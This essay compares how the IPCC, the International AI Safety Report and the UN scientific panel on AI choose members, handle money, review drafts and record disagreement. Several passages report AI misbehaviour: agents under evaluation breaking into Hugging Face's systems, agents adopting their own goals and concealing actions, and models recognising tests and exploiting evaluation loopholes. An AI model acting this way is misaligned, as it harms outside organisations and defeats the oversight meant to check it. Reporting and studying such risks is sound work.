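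On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole and appointed all 40 people on it. A government that objected to one person could only vote against the whole list, abstain or put its complaint on the record. Ukraine abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian representative cited his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, as a possible conflict of interest, according to the UN record of the meeting.

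### The 40 members

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups, and the panel has members from all of them:

| UN regional group | Panel members |
|---|---|
| Western European and other states (including the US, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The Western group contains about 15% of the UN's member states but has 38% of the seats. Allocating seats strictly by number of member states would have given it six and Africa eleven. Africa has eight, though it would probably have had far fewer if members had been chosen in proportion to published AI research. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, a balance similar to that among the IPCC's seventh-assessment authors.

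Nationality is an imperfect guide to where people work, as Tandon found with the IPCC's authors. Four of the eight African members hold academic posts in Europe or North America, at Princeton, ETH Zurich, Dalhousie University in Canada and the University of Luxembourg. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso.

Most members are academics, and most of the academics are computer scientists. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page also lists Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Bilal Mateen, a physician by training and chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH. This range suits the panel's mandate, which covers AI's benefits and social effects as well as its dangers. All members serve in a personal capacity, but some hold public roles at home.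 Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

The two AI bodies also have people in common. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report. Another, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel in the July 2025 list. The UN's nominee on that list was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN AI Panel's secretariat. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few senior experts, and it helps each body know what the other is doing. But it also means that when the two reports agree, they are not two fully independent confirmations.

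### Nomination, selection and veto

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose authors? | Governments and observer organisations; the Bureau can add others | The rules provide for no nominations; the secretariat advises the Chair | Anyone could apply; governments could also nominate |
| Who selects them? | The Bureau of the working group, which governments elect | The Chair, whom the UK government commissioned | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names |
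| Can governments block a choice? | They can object but have no veto | No | The General Assembly can refuse to appoint, by vote |

No single government can veto an author at the IPCC, the UN AI Panel or the International AI Safety Report. Russia failed to change the IPCC's selection, and Ukraine failed to keep a Russian off the UN AI Panel. Governments appoint authors by name only at the UN AI Panel.

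Choosing who writes an assessment matters more when governments have little say over the text afterwards. A government that dislikes the IPCC's authors can still argue with them over every sentence of the summary. At the UN, member states have no further say over the text once they have appointed the panel. They can hear its co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they may reconsider its terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's next session, in 2027. Appointing the panel was therefore a government's main opportunity to influence what it would write, which helps explain why countries argued so much about nominations. Governments have no comparable opportunity with the AI Safety Report and have to rely on persuading the Chair.

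### Staff and money

The 2026 AI Safety Report had a secretariat of 14 people, nine from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Bengio's institute, Mila. Under the 2024 rules, their work includes collating the advisory panel's comments and coordinating the resulting edits, so they handle the text as well as the meetings. The British state owns the copyright, but its licence lets others reuse the text freely.

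The UK has a much larger role in this report than any one country has in an IPCC assessment, whose costs member governments and UN bodies share. The UK commissioned the report, chose its chair and supplies most of the staff. Some of the staff work for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models itself, so the writers may need to assess findings from an organisation that employs people working on the report. The UK also owns the copyright, but this gives ministers no right to edit the report, and Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

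The UN AI Panel relies on donations. In a resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat from existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions were public. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names as donors Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, and acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the resolution. The list includes no AI companies, although the resolution allowed them to contribute.

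A week after the Preliminary Report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised how little it revealed about these donations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the panel had given no amounts, no split between cash and help in kind, and no conditions. They found it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms should depend on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They would prefer a pooled fund, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report. They also made clear that none of this was evidence that donors had captured the panel. (Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network.)

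The panel's staffing raises a separate problem, its independence from the UN. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that governments wanted to limit them to administrative help. Member states also did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on several agencies. The Office, under Gill, coordinates the secretariat anyway, and its staff do the fundraising. Three people from the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the Preliminary Report, and nine rapporteurs came from elsewhere in the UN system, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU.

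The UN has taken some precautions. The three drafters answer to the panel on the substance of the text and to their university only on administrative matters. According to the United Nations, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation because the Office has policy goals of its own. The drafters' reporting line is a real safeguard because they have the most direct access to the wording. But the panel still depends on the Office for money and meetings, and many of the panel's founders did not want the Office in charge.

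### Company employees on the UN AI Panel

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft research lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank that develops the GigaChat models. Other members, including Jian Wang, have founded technology companies. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory in China.

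Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel, but they widely agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies. Oweke doubts that this is possible when four members work for such companies, and notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Membership is unpaid, so these four members depend on their employers for their salaries while they do the panel's work.

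A good argument for including them is that much of the knowledge about the most advanced models is inside companies, and a panel of outsiders could easily misunderstand how developers train and test them. The IPCC accepts authors from the oil industry on similar grounds. Four people, or five with Neznamov, cannot outvote the other 35, but a member doesn't need a majority to soften a paragraph, particularly if few colleagues know the subject well enough to object.

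The panel's first thematic brief, released in September 2026, shows how complicated these interests can be. It assessed an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested heavily in it. An employee of a competitor might welcome criticism of OpenAI. But the panel also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions, and a competitor that uses similar methods has reason to dislike that finding.

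In a smaller example, the Preliminary Report cites a magazine article on the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant that runs on GigaChat, a post by a Sberbank company about a new version of GigaChat, and a paper on Google's system for watermarking images. Any survey of AI would cite some work by companies, and these citations do not show that anyone acted improperly. To judge them, readers would need to know whether the members from Sberbank and Google helped write the passages that cite these sources.

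### Disclosure and what others publish

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. The UN presents this duty as a guarantee of impartial advice. Members are also "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN regulations govern their conduct.

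These safeguards deal with part of the problem. Members promise not to take instructions from a government or an employer about what to write, but that promise doesn't cover a member who owns shares in an AI company or hopes to be promoted there. The disclosure rule covers such interests, but the resolution does not say who should examine the declarations or when a member must withdraw from a discussion, and it does not require the UN to publish them. Tucker and colleagues objected that the public had seen no declarations from individual members. They called for full publication, rules on withdrawal and a standing committee to apply them. Dignum, one of the five, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes partly from a supporter of the idea.

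Other scientific bodies differ in how much they reveal. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. For the EU's scientific panel on AI, the body closest in subject matter, the European Commission publishes members' declarations of interest and biographies. The IPCC, however, keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Keeping members' forms private therefore does not by itself put the UN AI Panel below the IPCC's standard. The more important difference is that the IPCC has a published policy and a known committee to enforce it.

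Four days after the panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Ties to a company's funders are less direct than a salary from the company, and knowing someone's employer would not reveal them. If the panel had published declarations of interest and recorded who withdrew from which discussion, readers could have judged the ties for themselves when the brief came out.

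## How are the AI drafts reviewed, and what counts as evidence?

The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The AI Safety Report also goes to outside reviewers before publication, though readers see less of what the reviewers wrote. The UN AI Panel published its first report before consulting outside experts widely.

### Who reads the AI Safety Report in draft

The 2026 edition went through two stages of review, according to Bengio and colleagues. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair considered the comments on their text themselves and made the changes they thought appropriate.

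The acknowledgements name 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and 71 individuals listed as informal reviewers. The civil society organisations include Britain's Royal Society, the African Centre for Technology Studies and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as small firms such as Digital Umuganda in Rwanda. The individuals, listed without their employers, include the economist David Autor and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board.

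This is a much wider readership than the two or three referees who usually check a journal article. A developer can correct the writers about how it tests a model, but it can also ask them to describe the test more favourably. Five of the 30 civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Carnegie Endowment, employ someone who helped write the report. That person's colleagues can be tough critics, but they are less likely to question assumptions they share with the author.

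The published procedure for the AI Safety Report has no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors. The senior advisers come closest, but under the UK government's 2024 rules they also give the writers direction and support, so they review a text they have helped to shape.

The 2024 rules say that the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality. They don't require anyone to publish the comments or the replies, and the team does not appear to have done so. Readers can find out that OpenAI reviewed the draft, but not whether it objected to anything or the writers changed a passage as a result. Employees of companies or ministries may be franker if their comments stay private, but the IPCC publishes its review comments and still received more than 200,000 in its last assessment.

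### The UN panel's first three months

The UN AI Panel began without detailed rules of procedure because, Oweke explains, governments could not agree on a full set of principles for it and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write the rules themselves, whereas governments write them at the IPCC. Members therefore had to work out how to assess evidence while already assessing it.

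The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finished its Preliminary Report about three months after its first meeting. The panel says the work took one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones. Its members come from many disciplines and could check one another's sections. But in its account of the process, the panel mentions no outside review of the draft, and it describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". The IPCC consults outside experts before it publishes a report.

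Calling the report preliminary was a fair way to deal with the deadline, as the first Global Dialogue opened in July. The UN was less careful in its launch statement, in which Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said the realities the report described were "now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel's members work independently of governments, but nobody outside the panel seems to have verified their findings.

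The report shows some signs of haste. In a passage on education, the panel writes that AI tools have brought gains where teachers were well prepared, but it cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, which supplied schoolchildren with laptops. The reference list also includes the same paper on flattering chatbots twice in a row. These are small mistakes, and the claim about teachers may well be true. A reviewer who knew the research on education would probably have noticed the citation error, though that might not have led to a correction. IPCC reviewers questioned the Himalayan glacier date, and the authors kept it anyway.

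The panel has promised structured consultations with other scientists. Tucker and colleagues want it to also publish summaries of its meetings, records of its deliberations, the evidence people submit, and its responses to expert feedback. If it did all this, it would be more open than the AI Safety Report and, in some respects, than the IPCC, whose minutes don't always identify the speakers.

### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

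The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The brief assessed a breach that summer by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), so the panel had less than four months to gather the facts, agree on an interpretation and write it up.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The UN uses this label for documents that have not yet gone through its formal editing, so readers can infer little about the science from it. Oweke, writing before the brief appeared, noted that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. It is hard to judge how much less, and the press release for this brief mentions no outside reviewers. The IPCC sends even its technical papers out for review.

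The panel had good reason to hurry, because governments wanted to know what the breach meant while they were deciding how to respond, and the next annual report is not due until May 2027. The panel also separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents, so a reader can accept the first and doubt the second. But early accounts of a security breach often change as investigators learn more. If the panel later revises its account, it will need to mark the changes clearly, because officials will already have used the first version.

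### What the writers may cite

The 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report are looser than the IPCC's on work that has not been peer-reviewed. Writers may cite such work because the field moves so quickly, but they must cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The rules do not define high quality or make anyone responsible for checking it. The UN panel's description of its process contains no rule on sources, and Tucker and colleagues have asked the panel to publish how it assesses evidence.

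Both AI reports cite blogs and news stories, which the IPCC would not normally allow. The UN panel cites a Google blog post and a Reuters story on how fast ChatGPT gained users. The International AI Safety Report cites Reuters for Meta's spending plans and several posts from a research organisation's blog. A news story is an adequate source for spending plans, but the blog posts matter more because some contain research results that the reports use as evidence.

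The AI Safety Report has one safeguard that the UN panel lacks. An asterisk marks any reference that a for-profit AI company published, or for which more than half the authors work at such a company, so readers can see how much a passage relies on industry sources. Of the first 100 references, 45 have an asterisk, partly because the opening chapter lists many commercial models as examples.

The team has not applied the asterisk consistently, however. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, came almost entirely from Google researchers, but its reference has no asterisk. Neither does the reference for a 2022 paper by a largely OpenAI team on training models with human feedback. Both papers appeared at a leading academic conference, so the writers may have reserved the asterisk for company research that had not been peer reviewed. But they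 don't define it that way, and peer review doesn't remove an author's interest in the result.

### Where the doubling time comes from

The UN panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the data the companies choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its claims about what AI can do. One of their examples is the estimated doubling time of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

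This figure comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models. Its researchers estimate how long human professionals take to complete a set of software tasks, and give the same tasks to AI agents. They then work out the task length at which a model succeeds a certain share of the time, usually 50% or 80%. Bengio and colleagues report that the length at 80% success rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about 30 minutes by 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. They warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and point out that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real software work difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

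The UN panel's executive summary says that "one study" found a doubling every four to seven months. The summary does not name the study, but the panel's reference list includes three works by METR on the subject. The summary limits the finding to certain software tasks but omits the success rate, which is also a condition in METR's method. Business Standard (2026), an Indian newspaper, then reported that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months", without mentioning software.

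Going from 30 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes four doublings, which would take 28 months at seven months per doubling and 16 months at four. A government planning for the slower rate would have a year less than it expected if the faster rate turned out to be right.

Some of the evidence for the faster rate came from the leaders of the AI Safety Report. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported that the length of task the best systems could complete half the time had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. Tripling in seven months means doubling about every four and a half months. Their full report, four months later, still gave the trend as a doubling every seven months. That is defensible, since two measurements from one year are a weak basis for a forecast, but a range would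 have told readers more.

Calling this figure "developer-adjacent" is only partly fair. METR needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, but it does not sell AI models itself, and the AI Safety Report does not mark its study with an asterisk. METR has also published results that the companies can't have welcomed. In one study, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex coding tasks when they used AI, though they believed it was speeding them up. The AI Safety Report cites that result too.

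A more serious weakness is that both assessments depend on one organisation for the trend. The UN panel also cites the AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for the claim that AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. When both reports make the same claim, readers should check whether they used the same source before treating it as better established.

### Why use developers' evidence at all

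Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build and test the most advanced systems, and least of all about those used only internally. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, after running their own tests, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An assessment that excluded evidence from companies would have had to omit one of the most important developments of the year.

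A company's statement that its product might be dangerous is also easier to believe than a statement that it is safe, because a warning could drive away customers or bring in regulators. This reasoning has limits, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and companies choose which tests to publish.

Excluding research that has not yet been peer-reviewed would also cause long delays. METR first published its doubling time in March 2025, and Bengio and colleagues cited that early version. By the time of the Preliminary Report, the study had appeared in the proceedings of a major academic conference, so the UN panel could cite the peer-reviewed version. Writers who had waited for peer review would have missed a widely discussed finding that later passed it.

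Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for the interests behind developers' evidence, not to ignore that evidence. The asterisks in the AI Safety Report help, but they show only who produced a result. The writers would help readers more by also saying whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test and, if nobody had, how much weight they gave the result. The UN panel could easily adopt this practice, since it already argues that AI needs the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft receive.

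### Speed and scrutiny

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. The AI Safety Report comes out every year, and its leaders found even this too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote an article explaining why they were publishing a First Key Update nine months after the first edition. Models that reason through a problem step by step were new in January 2025, and by October millions of people were using them every day. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the update a "timely, evidence-based snapshot" and a bridge to the full 2026 report.

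The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* came out on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), and the full edition followed ten weeks later. Although the update is shorter than the annual edition, people beyond a small writing team contributed to it. It lists senior advisers, as the annual edition does, and the Australian government names its own representative on the Expert Advisory Panel and four Australian organisations that contributed. How long these advisers and contributors had to comment is unclear, but two updates and a full report came out in under four months, so they can't have had anything like the eight weeks that the IPCC normally allows for each main draft.

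The case for speed is strong because findings about AI go out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition included a forecast about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Experts gave AI models an even chance of solving 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In July the UN panel reported a leading score of 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but anyone who relied on the forecast would have been badly wrong within five months. An assessment of AI on the IPCC's timetable would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

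Careful review takes more time than the AI bodies have allowed. The IPCC's two main rounds of review take about 16 weeks, longer than the UN panel spent on its whole Preliminary Report. With more time, outside experts could have corrected the report's references and asked why the summary left out the success rate behind the doubling time.

Frequent publication partly makes up for this, because the authors can correct a mistake in the next edition instead of waiting six years. They still have to learn of the mistake and tell readers they have corrected it. The IPCC has a written procedure for reporting errors. The 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report have nothing similar. The UN panel has committed to revising its findings, but its first report doesn't explain how an outsider should report an error.

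Speed is also a poor reason for keeping review comments private. Publishing them with the final report, as the IPCC does, adds nothing to the time reviewers need. The teams behind the two AI reports could do the same, including the comments they had no time to address. Other scientists could then take up those points, and the authors would have a list of questions to start the next edition with.

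## What happens when the experts disagree?

Published review comments would show what people objected to in a draft, but some objections remain unresolved after every round of review. Each body then needs a way to finish its report without pretending that everyone agrees.

### The written rules

The IPCC's governing principles require its members to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If members cannot agree on a question of procedure, they follow the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow voting. They do not vote on the text of a report. Members who disagree with the text explain their views and can ask the IPCC to record them. Differing views about the science go into the report itself, and those about policy or procedure go into the record of the session.

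In *Aspiring to consensus* (2025), Jim Skea, who has chaired the IPCC since 2023, gives two examples of countries using footnotes to record disagreement, both from a 2007 report on cutting emissions. Austria's footnote, to a sentence on how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030, stated only that it "could not agree". Tuvalu's footnote questioned the description of some forest projects as low-cost and cited the page of the full report stating that costs rise significantly when other possible uses of the land are included. Tuvalu's footnote is much more useful, because a reader can look up the page and judge who was right.

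Scientists with a minority view can have it recorded in an IPCC report without a government's support. The IPCC's procedures require Lead Authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them, and to record valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. If significant differences remain, the review editors must make sure that an annex describes them. But the authors decide which minority views are valid, and most authors presumably hold the majority view.

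Under the UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report, the Chair and secretariat try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules give this option only to panel members, who are nominated by governments and the UN, and not to the writers or senior advisers. A company executive nominated by a government could therefore record a dissent even though a professor who drafted the disputed section could not.

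The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a disclaimer instead of a rule for handling disagreement. The panel writes that its Preliminary Report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member need endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably should be "unanimous". The same slip appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the panel. The panel seems to have reused that report's disclaimer but changed "majority consensus" to "broad consensus". "Majority" at least implies that more than half the members agreed, while a "broad" consensus on a panel of 40 could mean that 25 members agreed or that 39 did.

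The UN's Q&A on the panel covers how the UN chose the members and who runs the secretariat, but not how the members settle disputes. In July, Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority positions. The panel does not appear to have done so. Its leaders write its rules of procedure, so they could adopt a decision rule without waiting for governments to agree on one.

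### One recorded dissent

Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel used the option to dissent in the first version of the AI Safety Report, the interim report of May 2024. The nominee thought the language would give readers the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and feared that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. The objection was to the tone of the whole report, not to a particular finding.

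Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition has a section for differing views. The 2024 rules still applied to the 2025 edition, so the nominees presumably accepted the text or did not think a dissenting footnote was worth the effort. That option may have lapsed by the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role in that edition as "technical feedback only" and do not mention a right to dissent.

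### Loss of control in three editions

The AI Safety Report deals with most disagreement in the main text. The 2024 rules required it to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". One of the most disputed subjects is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

The 2024 interim report found broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control, but no such agreement about future systems. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but worth attention because the harm would be so severe. The report added that the dispute was hard to resolve because experts had no agreed method for estimating the probability.

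The 2025 edition described the same groups, but the risk that the last group had called "low-likelihood" was now "modest-likelihood". It also noted that some experts took seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction. The 2026 edition again concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities and reported a wide range of opinion about the future. Bengio and colleagues report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers might release a model without noticing a dangerous capability.

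All three editions of the International AI Safety Report make clear that experts disagree and describe the main positions fairly, but they don't show how many experts hold each one. It is unclear whether "modest" was meant to be higher than "low". The change in wording could reflect new evidence, a different set of experts or an editor's taste.

### Calibrated language

The IPCC tries to prevent this kind of confusion with calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for confidence and likelihood. The likelihood terms correspond to ranges of probability:

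| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and are not tied to percentages. Authors choose one based on how strong the evidence is and how much the published research agrees.

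One of Skea's examples is the sixth assessment's conclusion that warming was "likely" to pass 1.5°C before 2100 if emissions in 2030 matched what countries had promised before the 2021 climate summit. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that warming would stay within 1.5°C. "Very likely" would have required a probability of at least 90%. The sixth assessment also states, with high confidence, that finance is moving only slowly towards the goals of the Paris Agreement. A probability would be odd there, because the sentence describes what is already happening, but the label still indicates that the evidence is solid.

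Fixed terms also let readers see how a judgement changes over time. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. By 2007 it had "very high confidence" that human activities had caused warming, and in the sixth assessment it called human influence "unequivocal".

The IPCC's likelihood terms can be hard to interpret. Skea quotes a sentence from the fifth assessment, under the title "Over-enthusiastic use of likelihood language", about emissions paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to limit warming to 2°C. A reader needs the table to work out that this means a probability of 33% or more. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues also found in experiments that people interpret the terms as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem.

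Neither AI body has adopted a scale like this. Bengio and colleagues write that AI adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%", but a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means a probability of 60% or 95%. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", where "may" could mean almost any probability above zero.

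The 2026 AI Safety Report adds scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues describe several plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. They do not say how probable each path is, so an official can use the list to test a plan against different futures but not to decide which future to spend most on preparing for.

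Forecasts with numbers are more helpful than words like "plausible", partly because they can be shown to be wrong. AI models passed the 2026 edition's forecast for the FrontierMath test within months, which showed that the experts had underestimated them.

The IPCC's likelihood terms would be hard to apply to the largest AI risks. Climate scientists can often base a probability on physical models and long records, whereas a probability of losing control of AI would rest mostly on opinion. The confidence terms would be easier to adopt, because the UN panel could use them to distinguish findings supported by many consistent studies from those supported by one or two disputed ones without inventing a percentage.

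### The ice missing from the 2007 sea-level estimate

Authors can use calibrated language carefully and still hide a serious disagreement by leaving the disputed part out of the estimate. The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the end of the twenty-first. The range included the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of ice on land, but excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", the possibility that ice sheets and glaciers would slide into the sea faster than before.

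Before the IPCC's 2007 report, scientists had observed glaciers speeding up in Greenland and Antarctica, but they had not agreed on a model of the process. The report therefore gave a range for sea-level rise based on the processes that were understood, and described in words what the range left out. It stated that it could not exclude a larger rise and calculated, as an illustration, that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range.

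The range was much easier to quote than the caveat. The previous assessment, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. The two teams had treated uncertainty differently, and the new observations of the ice sheets were a reason for more concern, but anyone who compared only the two ranges might have thought that the worst case had improved by almost 30 centimetres.

The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the estimate later that year in *The Limits of Consensus*, an article in the journal Science. They accepted that consensus had helped give the IPCC's early findings credibility. But they argued that now the main findings were well established, policymakers also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a search for consensus can exclude or play down. They wanted authors to explain what the models left out and to make more use of other evidence,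 such as past climates and structured surveys of expert judgement. Their argument matters most to people who plan for bad outcomes. An engineer designing a flood barrier, for example, needs to know about the top of the range, where the experts disagreed most in 2007.

Later assessments took more account of ice flow. In 2013 the IPCC included it in a likely range of 26 to 82 centimetres of sea-level rise for the last two decades of the century, across all its emissions scenarios. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by several tenths of a metre more. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high. The two ranges use slightly different periods, so they are not exactly comparable. The 2021 report also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. Its authors could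 agree to include that figure because they did not have to agree on its probability.

The UN panel's September brief on the breach at Hugging Face, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, comes close to this approach. On its page for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that the brief does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. The panel also warned against treating this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. In the brief, the panel notes that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely" (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). This describes the disagreement more clearly than the Preliminary Report's summary, where the panel refers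 to catastrophic outcomes without mentioning that experts disagree about them.

### Critics on the contributor list

An assessment can also represent disagreement by including contributors who disagree. The writers of the 2026 AI Safety Report included Sayash Kapoor, and its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should not build policy around fears of an uncontrollable superintelligence. Hinton has warned repeatedly that AI could wipe out humanity.

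The sceptics appear to have played a substantive part in the report. Kapoor belonged to the group that wrote the text, and Narayanan, who had advised on the earlier editions, agreed to do so again. The 2026 edition also includes points that a sceptic would want to see. It describes AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems fail at some simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones, and it treats a plateau in progress as a real possibility.

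However, other writers might have included these points anyway. Without the review comments, outsiders cannot tell which passages Kapoor or Narayanan changed or which arguments they lost. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or even the Chair, so contributors do not have to defend every sentence. But Bengio and colleagues also cite the contributions of more than 100 experts as evidence of the report's quality, so listing the critics adds to its authority whether or not they agree with it.

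Critics who join such a project also have limited influence over the questions it covers. Someone who thinks the harms AI already causes deserve more attention than those at the frontier can improve a chapter on frontier risks but cannot change its subject. The organisers could easily reduce these doubts by giving writers and senior advisers the same right to a dissenting footnote that the government nominees had in 2024. If Kapoor and Narayanan then chose not to use it, their silence would be stronger evidence of agreement than it is now.

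### Does the UN panel smooth disagreement over?

The UN panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In July, Tucker and colleagues objected that it had instead presented a "smoothed broad consensus". They did not see disagreement among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions as a defect, and wanted the panel to set out competing views, explain the basis for each, and use calibrated language.

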